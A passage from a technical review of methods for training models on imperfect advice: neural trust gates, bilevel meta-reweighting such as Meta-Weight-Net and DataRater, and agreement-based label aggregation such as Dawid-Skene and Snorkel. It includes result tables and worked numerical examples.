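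The gains were small. When the weights were computed only once, accuracy was 0.07 to 0.84 percentage points higher than with ordinary distillation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed street numbers). With 7,500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, it rose from 68.27% to 69.01%, but the weighted version also used 2,000 correct labels that ordinary distillation didn't have. Increasing the number of labelled images to 10,000 raised ordinary distillation's accuracy to 72.48%, partly because the extra labels also improved the advisor.

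In a direct comparison with 7,500 labelled images and weights updated after every pass, this method reached 70.59% on CIFAR-10 and fidelity weighting reached 69.31%. Using both gave 71.20%. On CIFAR-100, the two methods scored nearly the same.

Even knowing exactly which advice is wrong may not make the learner more accurate overall. In *JetCoRD*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) classified the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They used the correct label for every training example to give the advisor's output a weight of 0 when it was wrong and between 0.5 and 1, depending on its margin, when it was right. The learner's only inputs were the advisor's features and outputs. On a task with ten classes, accuracy rose by 0.80, 0.38 and 0.24 points on three weak classes but fell by similar amounts on others, and overall accuracy didn't change. Other models they fitted to the same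 features gave essentially no improvement, which suggests that the information in the features limited accuracy.

### Neural trust functions

For language models, the most developed version of the direct recipe is the neural trust function, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its input is the advisor's hidden state, the list of numbers that the last layer computes at the final token of the answer. The smallest advisor, Qwen3-0.6B, has 1,024 numbers in this list. The hidden state can reflect both the question and the answer because the computation at that token can draw on all the earlier text.

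The gate is a small network with four layers of width 512, or eight of width 1,024 for mathematics. It outputs one number, which a sigmoid function turns into a score between 0 and 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy between this score and the right-or-wrong mark. The advisor has to process every example anyway to produce its labels, so the gate adds little computation.

In tests on chess puzzles, a gate reading the last layer at the final answer token reached an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.765 for the first layer. A gate reading the last token of the question, before the advisor has written a move, reached 0.744. It can use that token to estimate how hard the puzzle is and perhaps which move the advisor is about to play, so much of the improvement from 0.744 to 0.956 probably comes from the answer itself.

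The gate needed many labels to reach that level. Its AUROC was 0.759 with 100 marked puzzles, 0.842 with 1,000, 0.890 with 10,000, and 0.956 with 50,000.

### Results in question answering, mathematics and chess

To test the gate, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the advice with the highest scores and trained larger models on it. They compared these models with ones trained on the same number of examples chosen at random, chosen by the advisor's own confidence, or given correct labels. In question answering and mathematics, they used the correct labels to decide how many examples to keep, but not which ones. Someone without those labels would have to choose the number another way.

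The table gives the learner's accuracy in percent for seven of the 21 combinations of advisor and learner:

| Task | Learner | Before training | Random advice | Most confident advice | Gate | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Questions | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
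| AIME mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess | OLMo2-13B | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess | Qwen3-14B | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

For question answering, the gate was trained on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and then filtered advice on five other benchmarks. It beat the advisor's plain confidence in all eight combinations. The advisor's confidence was a stronger baseline when its prompt included five worked examples. With the Qwen models, this baseline was never more than 0.6 points below the gate and beat it once. With OLMo2-13B, the gate was 3 points better.

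The Llama result is the most convincing of the mathematics results because Llama improved with the gate but got worse with random or confidence-filtered advice. Qwen models are known to improve even when the training signal is unrelated to correctness, and random advice already gave them most of the gain from correct labels. For Qwen3-4B, a 72-billion-parameter model built to judge mathematical solutions chose better examples than the gate did, and Qwen3-4B then reached 23.3%.

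In chess, the results depended on the model family. OLMo2-13B scored 13 points lower when trained with the gate than when trained on correct labels, while Qwen3-14B scored about 4 points higher. Using each trained Qwen model as the advisor for the next larger one raised Qwen3-14B's score further, to 48.2%.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call a result "near-lossless" when a statistical test finds no significant difference between the gate and correct labels, which doesn't prove that the two are equal. In question answering, the gate was significantly better in one of the eight combinations, significantly worse in two, and not significantly different in five. Each test was one-sided, in the direction of the observed difference. The three significant p-values were between 0.025 and 0.033, so a two-sided test at the 5% level would have found no significant difference in any of the eight.

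### Near-perfect scores on some benchmarks

The gate's AUROC in question answering varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | OLMo2-1B as advisor | Qwen3-0.6B as advisor |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SciQ | 0.781 | 0.851 |
| SocialIQA | 0.689 | 0.761 |

Scores this close to 1 are surprising for such small advisors. They are also higher than the scores of gates trained and tested on the same benchmark. Those gates scored 0.817 on average, compared with 0.921 for the gate trained on MMLU and Qwen3-0.6B's advice. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the size of the MMLU training set, which has about 100,000 examples, while most of the others have 1,000 to 10,000. But more data alone doesn't explain why the improvement is so uneven.

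Another possibility is that the gate had been trained on some of the same questions. MMLU has only about 16,000 exam questions of its own, so a training set of 100,000 must include material from elsewhere. If that material includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, the gate could have memorised the right answers to them. This overlap is unconfirmed, but until someone checks it, the 0.69 to 0.85 on SciQ and SocialIQA is a safer guide to how well the gate works on new questions.

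### A preference for easy examples

A gate that keeps the advice most likely to be right will mostly keep easy examples. With Qwen3-1.7B as advisor on a set of olympiad problems, the gate kept 239 of the 335 easiest problems (71%) but only 14 of the 890 hardest (under 2%). An automatic check found the answer correct for 3 of those 14.

Easy examples could themselves explain some of the learner's gains. To test this in chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random advice with the same spread of puzzle ratings as the gate's selection:

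| Learner | Random advice | Random, matched for difficulty | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 |

Difficulty accounts for about four-fifths of the gate's advantage for the smallest learner and a third for the next smallest. For the two largest learners, matching the difficulty made random advice slightly worse, so the gate's advantage must come from something else.

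Another test helps to explain how filtered advice could beat correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles the gate had selected but replaced the advisor's moves with the listed solutions, which changed fewer than 5% of the labels. Trained on the solutions, Qwen3-14B scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the advisor's moves and well above the 39.9% it scored when trained on correct labels for other puzzles. Most of the advantage therefore came from the gate's choice of puzzles, which someone with correct labels for the whole pool could also make.

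The listed solutions aren't always the best moves. When the gate kept a move that counted as wrong, a chess engine often rated that move higher than the listed one. This may be why the replacement slightly lowered accuracy for all four learners.

### When the task format changes

The gate transfers between benchmarks with the same format but not between formats. A gate trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.556, close to guessing. But its calibration error was only 0.034, so its scores matched the advisor's accuracy on average but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The constant weight of 0.82 for the thousand items has the same flaw.

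Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried to train a general gate on about a million examples of an advisor predicting the next token in ordinary text, but the gate did not work reliably on multiple-choice questions. A new task format may therefore need its own marked examples, perhaps thousands if chess is typical.

### Choosing a threshold

A hard gate also needs a threshold, the lowest score at which it accepts advice. To set one, Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a calibration set, which is a further set of trusted examples from the data to be filtered. Let $n$ be the number of calibration examples that score above a threshold and $\hat r$ the share of them with wrong advice. For a threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate among accepted labels is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no higher than

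$$U = \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The square-root term in $U$ allows for luck in a small sample. Suppose the limit is 10% wrong labels and $\delta$ is 0.05. If 4 of 200 accepted examples are wrong, $U$ is 0.020 + 0.087 = 0.107, and the threshold fails. If 6 of 300 are wrong, the observed error rate is the same, but $U$ is 0.020 + 0.071 = 0.091, and the threshold passes. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 150 accepted examples to pass. A gate that accepts only 16% of the advice needs almost 1,900 calibration examples to get 300 accepted ones.

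Trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee, because one of them may pass by luck. With 20 independent tries, each with a 5% chance of a misleading bound, the chance of at least one misleading bound is 64%. Thresholds tested on the same examples aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. The standard correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the bound for 6 errors in 300 rises to 0.120, and the threshold no longer passes.

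This problem came up in the chess experiments, which used 3,000 calibration examples, 3,000 candidate thresholds and a $\delta$ of 0.1. After the correction, the lowest bound was 15.1%, so no threshold met the 10% limit. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore reported the uncorrected version, which accepted 16.1% of the advice. Its error rate on separate data still stayed below 10%. They suggest trying fewer thresholds, or choosing one on half of the calibration set and checking it on the other half.

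The bound also covers only the average error rate over everything the gate accepts. With the thousand items, a gate could accept all 800 labels on A, 40 of them wrong, and 44 labels on B, all of them wrong. Its error rate would be 84 in 844, just under 10%.

### An accurate gate and a lopsided learner

A gate can also predict correctness well and still leave the learner unable to use some of the labels. Feng (2026), in *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, trained a small language model on advice from three larger ones about restaurant reviews. The learner was given evidence and had to either mark a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, or choose between answering a request for a recommendation and abstaining.

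The gate was a simple statistical model with 16 inputs, including the advisors' confidence, their agreement and a verifier's score. It was fitted to answers on 353 human-labeled examples and had an AUROC of 0.909 on held-out examples. The experiment then used it on 3,977 more examples, on which nobody had checked its accuracy.

Compared with training on all the advice, weighting the accepted advice by the gate's score raised accuracy on 267 test examples from 46.8% to 63.4%. The share of correct decisions for each label, averaged over three training runs, gives a different picture:

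| Correct label | All advice | Gated and weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 79% | 3% |
| Refuted | 0% | 0% |
| Not enough information | 64% | 96% |
| Answer | 100% | 100% |
| Abstain | 0% | 75% |

The learner gained the ability to abstain but almost stopped recognising supported claims. In two of the three runs, it marked all 167 claims as lacking enough information. This is partly because the decision rule required a probability of at least 0.55 to count a claim as supported or refuted, and the highest probabilities in those two runs were 0.542 and 0.545.

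Using the gate only to accept or reject advice worked slightly better than using it to weight the advice, with 66.0% accuracy. Training directly on the labels that came with the examples, most of them not made by people, gave 58.8% accuracy. But this method had the highest F1 score, which counts all five labels equally, at 0.586, compared with 0.530 for accepting or rejecting advice and 0.477 for weighting it.

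The gate also rejected advice unevenly across labels. For 227 of the 1,122 claims originally labelled "refuted", none of the three advisors' answers passed the threshold, and the training data still used the highest-scoring answer. The same happened for only 26 of the 1,182 claims labelled as lacking enough information. In the final training data, 815 claims were marked as refuted and 1,491 as lacking enough information. The gate can't be the only cause of the failure on refuted claims, because the learner trained on all the advice also got every one of them wrong. But the gate's AUROC of 0.909 didn't indicate that the problem would remain.

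## Can the weights be learned from the learner's results on trusted examples?

An indirect method learns the weights by searching for those that give the learner a low loss on the trusted set. The trusted examples still need correct labels, but nobody has to run the advisor on them. A gate fitted to the advisor's correctness, by contrast, needs examples of where the advisor was right and where it was wrong.

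### Two nested problems

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on the $i$-th piece of advice for a learner with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell^v_j(\theta)$ be the loss on the $j$-th of $M$ trusted examples. The inner problem is to train the learner with a given set of weights:

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The outer problem is to find the weights whose learner has the lowest trusted loss:

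$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell^v_j\big(\theta^*(w)\big)$$

Researchers call this bilevel optimisation, or meta-learning. The outer loss, which is used to choose the weights, can't be the weighted training loss. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) points out that setting every weight to zero would minimise that loss but teach the learner nothing.

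Solving the two problems exactly would mean training a new learner for every set of weights tried. A dataset of a million examples also has a million weights to set.

### Looking one step ahead

Ren and colleagues replace the full training run with a single trial step. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on the $i$-th example in a batch, and $g_v$ the average gradient on the trusted examples. If the learner takes a step of size $\alpha$ with weights $\epsilon_i$, its new parameters are

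$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \theta - \alpha \sum_i \epsilon_i\, g_i$$

For a small step, the trusted loss changes by about $-\alpha \sum_i \epsilon_i\,(g_v \cdot g_i)$. The inner product $g_v \cdot g_i$ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. Training on the example lowers the trusted loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative.

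The method starts with every $\epsilon_i$ at zero and moves them one gradient step in the direction that lowers the trusted loss. Each weight is then proportional to its inner product. Negative values become zero, and the rest are rescaled to sum to one:

$$\tilde w_i = \max(0,\; g_v \cdot g_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\tilde w_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

The learner then goes back to its old parameters and takes a real step with these weights. If no inner product in the batch is positive, all the weights are zero.

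Suppose the trusted gradient is (1, 0) and a batch has three examples:

| Example gradient | Inner product | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, −2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The weighted gradient is (1.7, 0.4), while the plain average of the three is (0.5, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the weighted step lowers the trusted loss by about 0.17 and the plain one by about 0.05.

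These weights are not probabilities that the advice is right, because an inner product depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction. A label that the learner already predicts with near certainty has a gradient close to zero, so it gets little weight even if it is correct.

This approach can give different weights to labels on the same kind of input. On the thousand items, the gate that received only the kind of input gave all 200 labels on B the same weight of 0.30. When a learner gives two labels equal probability, the gradients for those labels on the same input are exact opposites. The learner's results on trusted B items can therefore raise the weights of the 60 right labels and lower those of the 140 wrong ones to zero. This works only if B items with the same answer have similar gradients and don't look too much like A items with the opposite answer.

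### The 2018 experiments

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR images with 40% of the labels made wrong. In one test, each wrong label was a different class chosen at random, and the trusted set had 1,000 images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 67.97% with ordinary training to 86.92% with learned weights. However, weights drawn at random for every batch reached 86.06% without any trusted images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 50.66% with ordinary training, 58.01% with random weights and 61.34% with learned weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights keep the network from memorising wrong labels, which is enough when the errors have no pattern.

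The second test changed 40% of the labels to a single "background" class, as might happen when annotators overlook objects. With 10 trusted images per class, learned weights raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.54% to 86.73%. Random weights reached 69.51%, so this test is much better evidence that learning the weights matters.

In a similar test with even fewer trusted images, cutting the trusted set to 15 lowered performance by only about 2 points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. But the error followed one simple rule, which a few images of each class are enough to reveal. An error confined to an unusual kind of image within a class would be easier to miss.

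### Meta-Weight-Net

Ren and colleagues' method computes new weights for every batch and keeps no rule that could score other examples. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a small network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, that takes an example's loss and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. After each trial step, the method adjusts this network to lower the trusted loss. If examples with a certain loss have gradients that align with the trusted gradient, the weight for that loss tends to rise.

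The learned curve relating weight to loss depends on the data. With random wrong labels, the weight fell as the loss rose. With correct labels but very unequal class sizes, the weight rose with the loss, because the rare classes had larger losses. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs labelled from the sellers' text, the weight first rose with the loss and then fell, so moderately hard examples got the most weight. Accuracy on this dataset rose from 68.94% to 73.72% with 7,000 trusted images.

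The CIFAR tests used 1,000 trusted images. "Swapped" labels moved only to one of two other classes chosen for each class:

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Ren and colleagues' method | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 95.60 | 92.38 | 94.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40%, random | 68.07 | 86.92 | 89.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40%, swapped | 70.77 | 85.66 | 87.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 79.95 | 72.99 | 78.76 |
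| CIFAR-100 | 40%, random | 51.11 | 60.79 | 67.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40%, swapped | 43.01 | 50.98 | 58.64 |

When all the labels were right, both methods did slightly to considerably worse than ordinary training. With 40% of labels swapped, Meta-Weight-Net was also less accurate than GLC, which uses trusted data to correct the loss for confusions between classes. GLC's accuracy was 88.92% on CIFAR-10 and 62.22% on CIFAR-100.

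A weighting function that depends only on the loss gives the same weight to any two examples with the same loss, so it can't express a rule such as "trust a surprising label on a rare class, but not on a common one". *CMW-Net* (2022) therefore makes the weighting depend on the class as well. That still wouldn't isolate a group like B, because B isn't a class.

The falling curve that suits random errors would also favour the wrong labels on B, as ranking by loss did. A curve with two peaks could in principle separate right labels from wrong ones there, but in real data the losses vary within each group and overlap between groups.

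### Uses with language models

The original methods were designed for moderate-scale classification, according to *DataFlex* (2026), and computing a signal for each example takes more computation as the model and the dataset grow. One way to reduce this computation is to learn a single weight for each source of data. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) does this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and two groups of responses, those that annotators chose and those they rejected.

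Even a weight for a whole source doesn't necessarily measure its quality. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) trained GPT-2 on Chinese and English text, with a validation set that was 60% one language and 40% the other. The method whose weights came closest to that mix did not have the lowest validation or test loss.

*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trained a 50-million-parameter model to score individual examples of web text. It adjusted the scorer to reduce the learner's loss on held-out text after two training steps. The held-out text was of the same mixed quality as the training text, so it was not strictly a trusted set. *DataRater* then dropped the lowest-scoring text, which was 75% of a collection called the Pile but only 10% of C4, which was already heavily filtered. At best, a 1-billion-parameter model needed 46.6% less computation to match its performance without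 this filtering.

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest to the problem of learning from a fallible advisor. It weights each synthetic conversation by how much training on it helps a model do well on real conversations, because with equal weights the model would copy the bad synthetic conversations as strongly as the good ones.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, worked with pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. They reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of the marks at random and trained Llama-2-7B on the result. A small network weighted each pair, using how far training had shifted the model towards each response. The average weights show how well it found the reversed pairs:

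| Task | Reversed | Weight on correct pairs | Weight on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Dialogue | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

At the 40% level, the weights on the dialogue task barely distinguished the two groups, so the gate was least effective where there was the most to filter out. On summaries at the same level, GPT-5.1 preferred the weighted model's output to an unweighted model's in 61.13% of comparisons. A fixed formula scored 49.38%, but at the 30% level it did about as well as the learned weights (61.50% against 61.13%).

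Qu and colleagues got these results without a trusted set. They translated each prompt into Chinese and back, and the outer loss rewarded the model for keeping the same preference. This had a higher win rate than an outer loss based on correct labels in four of six settings. But they tested only random reversals. A model that has learned a systematic error will probably prefer the same wrong response under both wordings, and the consistency check will then count the error as a success.

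### Computing cost

Ren and colleagues estimate that their method takes about three times as long as ordinary training, because each real step also needs a trial step and a calculation of how the weights affect that trial step. Training the scorer in *DataRater* took about 58.4% of the computation needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model. That is more than the scorer saved on any one model of that size, so it reduces total computation only if it is reused or the model is larger.

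Qu and colleagues avoid computing a gradient for each example. They shift the learner's parameters slightly along the gradient $d$ of the outer loss, first one way and then the other, and compare the example's loss at the two points:

$$g_i \cdot d \approx \frac{\ell_i(\theta + \epsilon d) - \ell_i(\theta - \epsilon d)}{2\epsilon}$$

In the three-example batch, the outer loss is the trusted loss, so $d$ is (1, 0). With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the first example's loss is about 0.02 higher at one point and 0.02 lower at the other. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by $2\epsilon$, which is 0.02, gives 2, the same inner product as before. The method also trains only a small set of added parameters, so the shifts take less computation.

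*ScaleBiO* (2024) applied nested weighting to models with more than 30 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning. It warns that weights chosen to improve one loss may produce a model that falls short on other goals, such as safety.

### Overfitting and a fading signal

The trusted set influences every step, so the learner can overfit to it. In *On the Stability and Generalization of First-order Bilevel Minimax Optimization* (2026), running either the inner or the outer problem for too long lowered the error on the validation set but raised it on test data. A larger trusted set helped. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning* (2026) instead mixes the learner's predictions with those of a label-correcting network in the outer loss. The learner still overfits if its share of the mix is too large, and the trusted labels hardly affect it if its share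 is too small.

A low loss on the trusted examples can also let wrong labels regain weight. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for very wide networks under certain conditions, training goes through three phases. The weights of wrong labels first fall to zero, then stay there while the learner fits the trusted set. In the third phase, the trusted gradient is so small that approximation errors can outweigh it, and those weights may rise again.

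The three-example batch shows how this can happen. Suppose the trusted gradient has shrunk from (1, 0) to (0.01, 0), and an error of (0, 0.02) is added to it. The weights change from 0.8, 0 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the harmful second example gets the weight that the third had. At the start, the same error would have changed the weights only slightly, to 0.81, 0 and 0.19.

It matters whether a weight is exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues cite *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), which shows that weighting may not improve on ordinary training if the network is large enough and every weight settles at a positive value. Such a network can eventually fit every example with a positive weight, including the wrong ones.

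To address this, Zhang and colleagues drop the trial step. They raise an example's weight if its features resemble those of trusted examples with the same label, and lower it if they resemble those with other labels. With 2,000 trusted images and 40% of CIFAR-100's labels shifted to a related class, this method reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training.

### Inputs missing from the trusted set

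The proof also assumes that examples of the same class resemble each other more than they resemble other classes. Systematic errors often occur where this fails. Sarcastic praise uses the same words as sincere praise, so its gradient under the wrong label, "positive", may align with the gradient of sincere reviews in the trusted set. If the trusted set has no sarcastic reviews, the method can give weight to the wrong labels and reject the right ones.

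If a kind of input is missing from the trusted set and has nothing in common with the trusted examples, all its inner products are near zero and the learner gets almost no labels for it. Random sampling makes such gaps likely. A kind that makes up 1% of inputs is missing from 37% of random trusted sets of 100 examples.

*DataRater* may show a mild form of this. Its lowest-rated text included garbled encodings and scanning errors, but also text in other languages, in a collection that was more than 97% English. The text in other languages may be fine and rated low only because it does little to lower an outer loss that comes almost entirely from English.

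Qu and colleagues similarly note that the correct labels in their own trusted set didn't guarantee that it was representative. Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, found that the choice of trusted examples strongly affects performance. They cluster the training data, use the clusters to choose the trusted examples, and only then have those examples' labels corrected. This should cover rare kinds of examples better than random sampling does, if the features used for clustering distinguish those kinds.

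### When most of the advice is wrong

Weighting can only select from the labels the advisor gave, so even perfect weights would keep just 60 of the 200 labels on B. *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise* (2019) makes this argument for noisy data in general and estimates new labels as well as weights. *L2B* (2022) learns one weight for the given label and another for the learner's own prediction. Removing the constraint that the two weights sum to 1 improved accuracy by 8.9% on CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong.

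Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision*, consider a model that is trained on weak labels and then labels data for a second model, the learner. They argue that if the labelling model is mostly wrong, reweighting its labels can't extract enough useful signal, so they update the labelling model itself. A copy of the learner takes one training step on the labels, and they adjust the labelling model to reduce the copy's loss on the trusted examples. The learner then trains on the new labels, skipping those with low confidence.

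They compared the methods on eight language tasks with cheap labels, most of them from hand-written rules. The table gives accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 for the last:

| Task | Cheap labels alone | Ren and colleagues' method | Meta-Weight-Net | Refined labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 85.73 | 87.28 | 85.96 | 89.92 | 92.61 |
| Question types (TREC) | 66.80 | 83.40 | 69.39 | 94.80 | 96.67 |
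| Hausa news topics | 46.13 | 55.67 | 48.63 | 59.11 | 81.57 |
| Names in text (CoNLL-03) | 69.20 | 79.15 | 69.54 | 88.41 | 92.27 |

Meta-Weight-Net had beaten Ren and colleagues' method on images, but here it did worse on seven of the eight tasks, probably because errors made by rules are easy to learn. The learner soon gives these errors a low loss. A function of the loss then can't distinguish them from correct labels, but their gradients can still conflict with those of the trusted examples.

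Refining the labels beat both weighting methods on all eight tasks, but this only partly supports the argument about mostly wrong advice. The initial labelling model was wrong more often than right on only one of the four tasks in the table, Hausa. Refinement there gained just 3.4 points over Ren and colleagues' method and remained 22 points below training on correct labels. The largest gain in accuracy, 11.4 points, came on TREC, where the initial model was right 69% of the time.

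## Can agreement among several advisors replace correct labels?

Most of the gates so far needed a trusted set. When several advisors label the same items, how often they agree also gives information about their accuracy. An advisor that keeps disagreeing with the rest is probably less accurate than they are, as long as the rest don't make the same mistakes as one another.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

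The classic method was developed for medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response. The method starts from a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current guess as correct and count how often each advisor gives each label.
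2. Use these rates to compute the probability of each possible correct label for every item. These probabilities become the new guess.

In step 2, the probability that item $i$ has the correct label $k$ is proportional to

$$\pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(a_{ij}\mid k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of items with label $k$, $a_{ij}$ is advisor $j$'s label for item $i$, and $\theta_j(a\mid k)$ is how often advisor $j$ answers $a$ when the correct label is $k$. Multiplying the rates assumes that the advisors' mistakes are unrelated once the correct label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends this assumption for crowd workers because they usually don't know each other and work in different places. This separation rules out copying, but many workers may still share a misconception.

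*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains that the fitted model amounts to a weighted vote. With two possible labels, an advisor that is right with probability $p$ whichever label is correct gets the log-odds weight $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This weight is 2.20 for an advisor with 90% accuracy and 0.41 for one with 60%. One 90% advisor therefore outvotes two 60% advisors, and it is still right 80% of the time when both disagree with it. Six 60% advisors would be needed to outvote it. With the original three advisors, a simple majority vote is right on 79% of items and the weighted vote on 90%.

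The weights are recoverable without correct labels because accuracy determines how often the advisors agree. The 90% advisor agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and they agree with each other on 52%. If $m_{12}$ is the agreement rate of two advisors with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$2m_{12}-1 = (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

The agreement rates between pairs of three advisors give three equations, with the advisors' accuracies as the three unknowns. If accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% solve these equations, so do 10%, 40% and 40%, because subtracting every accuracy from 100% leaves the agreement rates unchanged. Choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that the advisors are right more often than wrong.

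*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to rules that experts write as short programs. For example, one rule marks a sentence as saying that a chemical causes a disease if "causes" appears between the two names, and abstains otherwise. Snorkel estimates each rule's accuracy from how the rules agree, combines the votes on each item into a soft label, and trains the learner on these labels. On five tasks, the weighted votes were 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. Weighting helps little when most items get only one vote, since there are no other votes to weigh it against. It also helps little when many rules vote on each item and are better than chance on average, since the majority is then nearly always right.

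### Copies that look like experts

Suppose the three advisors are copies of one advisor with 70% accuracy. They agree on every item, so the majority vote always matches their label, and step 1 estimates each one's accuracy as 100%. Step 2 then treats their labels as certain, and further rounds change nothing. If a fourth, independent advisor with 90% accuracy joins them, it agrees with the copies on only 66% of items, so the method estimates its accuracy as 66%.

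Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme case. Five rules are independent and 99% accurate, while five others are copies of one rule that is right half the time. A model that assumes all ten rules are independent estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and the good rules 50%, because the copies always agree with one another and the good rules occasionally disagree.

Snorkel can look for pairs of rules that agree more often than their accuracies explain, and avoid counting them twice. This matters because people write many near-duplicates, such as two searches for similar phrases. Ratner and colleagues pooled 125 rules from a user study on finding married couples in text. Modelling the dependencies between these rules gave an F1 score of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best single participant's rules. On another task, adding too many dependencies made results worse.

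*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes Dawid and Skene's method as "a popularity contest for labels". People judge in a similar way. In *The Delusional Hedge Algorithm as a Model of Human Learning* (2024), Chuang, Zhu and Rogers asked students to classify hidden fruits using three advisors' opinions. The advisors used different cutoffs on the same scale, so they were right on 95%, 86% and 67% of fruits. The 86% advisor's cutoff lay between the other two, so that advisor was always in the majority.

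Students who never saw a correct answer rated the 86% advisor as the most accurate. An algorithm that updates its trust based on agreement also ranked that advisor first, giving it 0.76 of the total trust. When correct answers followed about a quarter or more of the rounds, both the students and the algorithm ranked the 95% advisor first.

### Reliability that depends on the input

A single accuracy for each advisor can't represent one that is good on kind A and bad on kind B. The simplest extension adds the difficulty of the item. In the GLAD model, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) presents it, the probability that annotator $m$ labels item $i$ correctly is

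$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i}}$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta_i$ is higher for easier items. An annotator with ability 2.2 is right 90% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 55% of the time when it is 0.1. As long as both numbers are positive, accuracy never falls below 50%, so hard items only push a skilled annotator towards guessing. On B, the advisor is right just 30% of the time.

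Yan and colleagues' model of annotator expertise is more flexible because it makes each annotator's error level a function of the input. Comparing agreement within each kind of input shows how this can work. Suppose the A and B advisor joins two others that are right 80% of the time everywhere, with independent errors. It agrees with each of them on 77% of A but only 38% of B, while they agree with each other on 68% of both. From these rates, without any correct labels, the equations give its accuracy on B as 30%. Its log-odds weight there is −0.85, so its vote counts as evidence against the label it gives.

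The result changes if two of the three advisors are right on only 30% of B. They agree with each other on 58% of B, and each agrees with the 80% advisor on 38%. Accuracies of 70%, 70% and 20% would produce the same agreement rates. A learner that assumes most advisors are better than chance will choose this second set of accuracies and reverse the only good advisor's answers.

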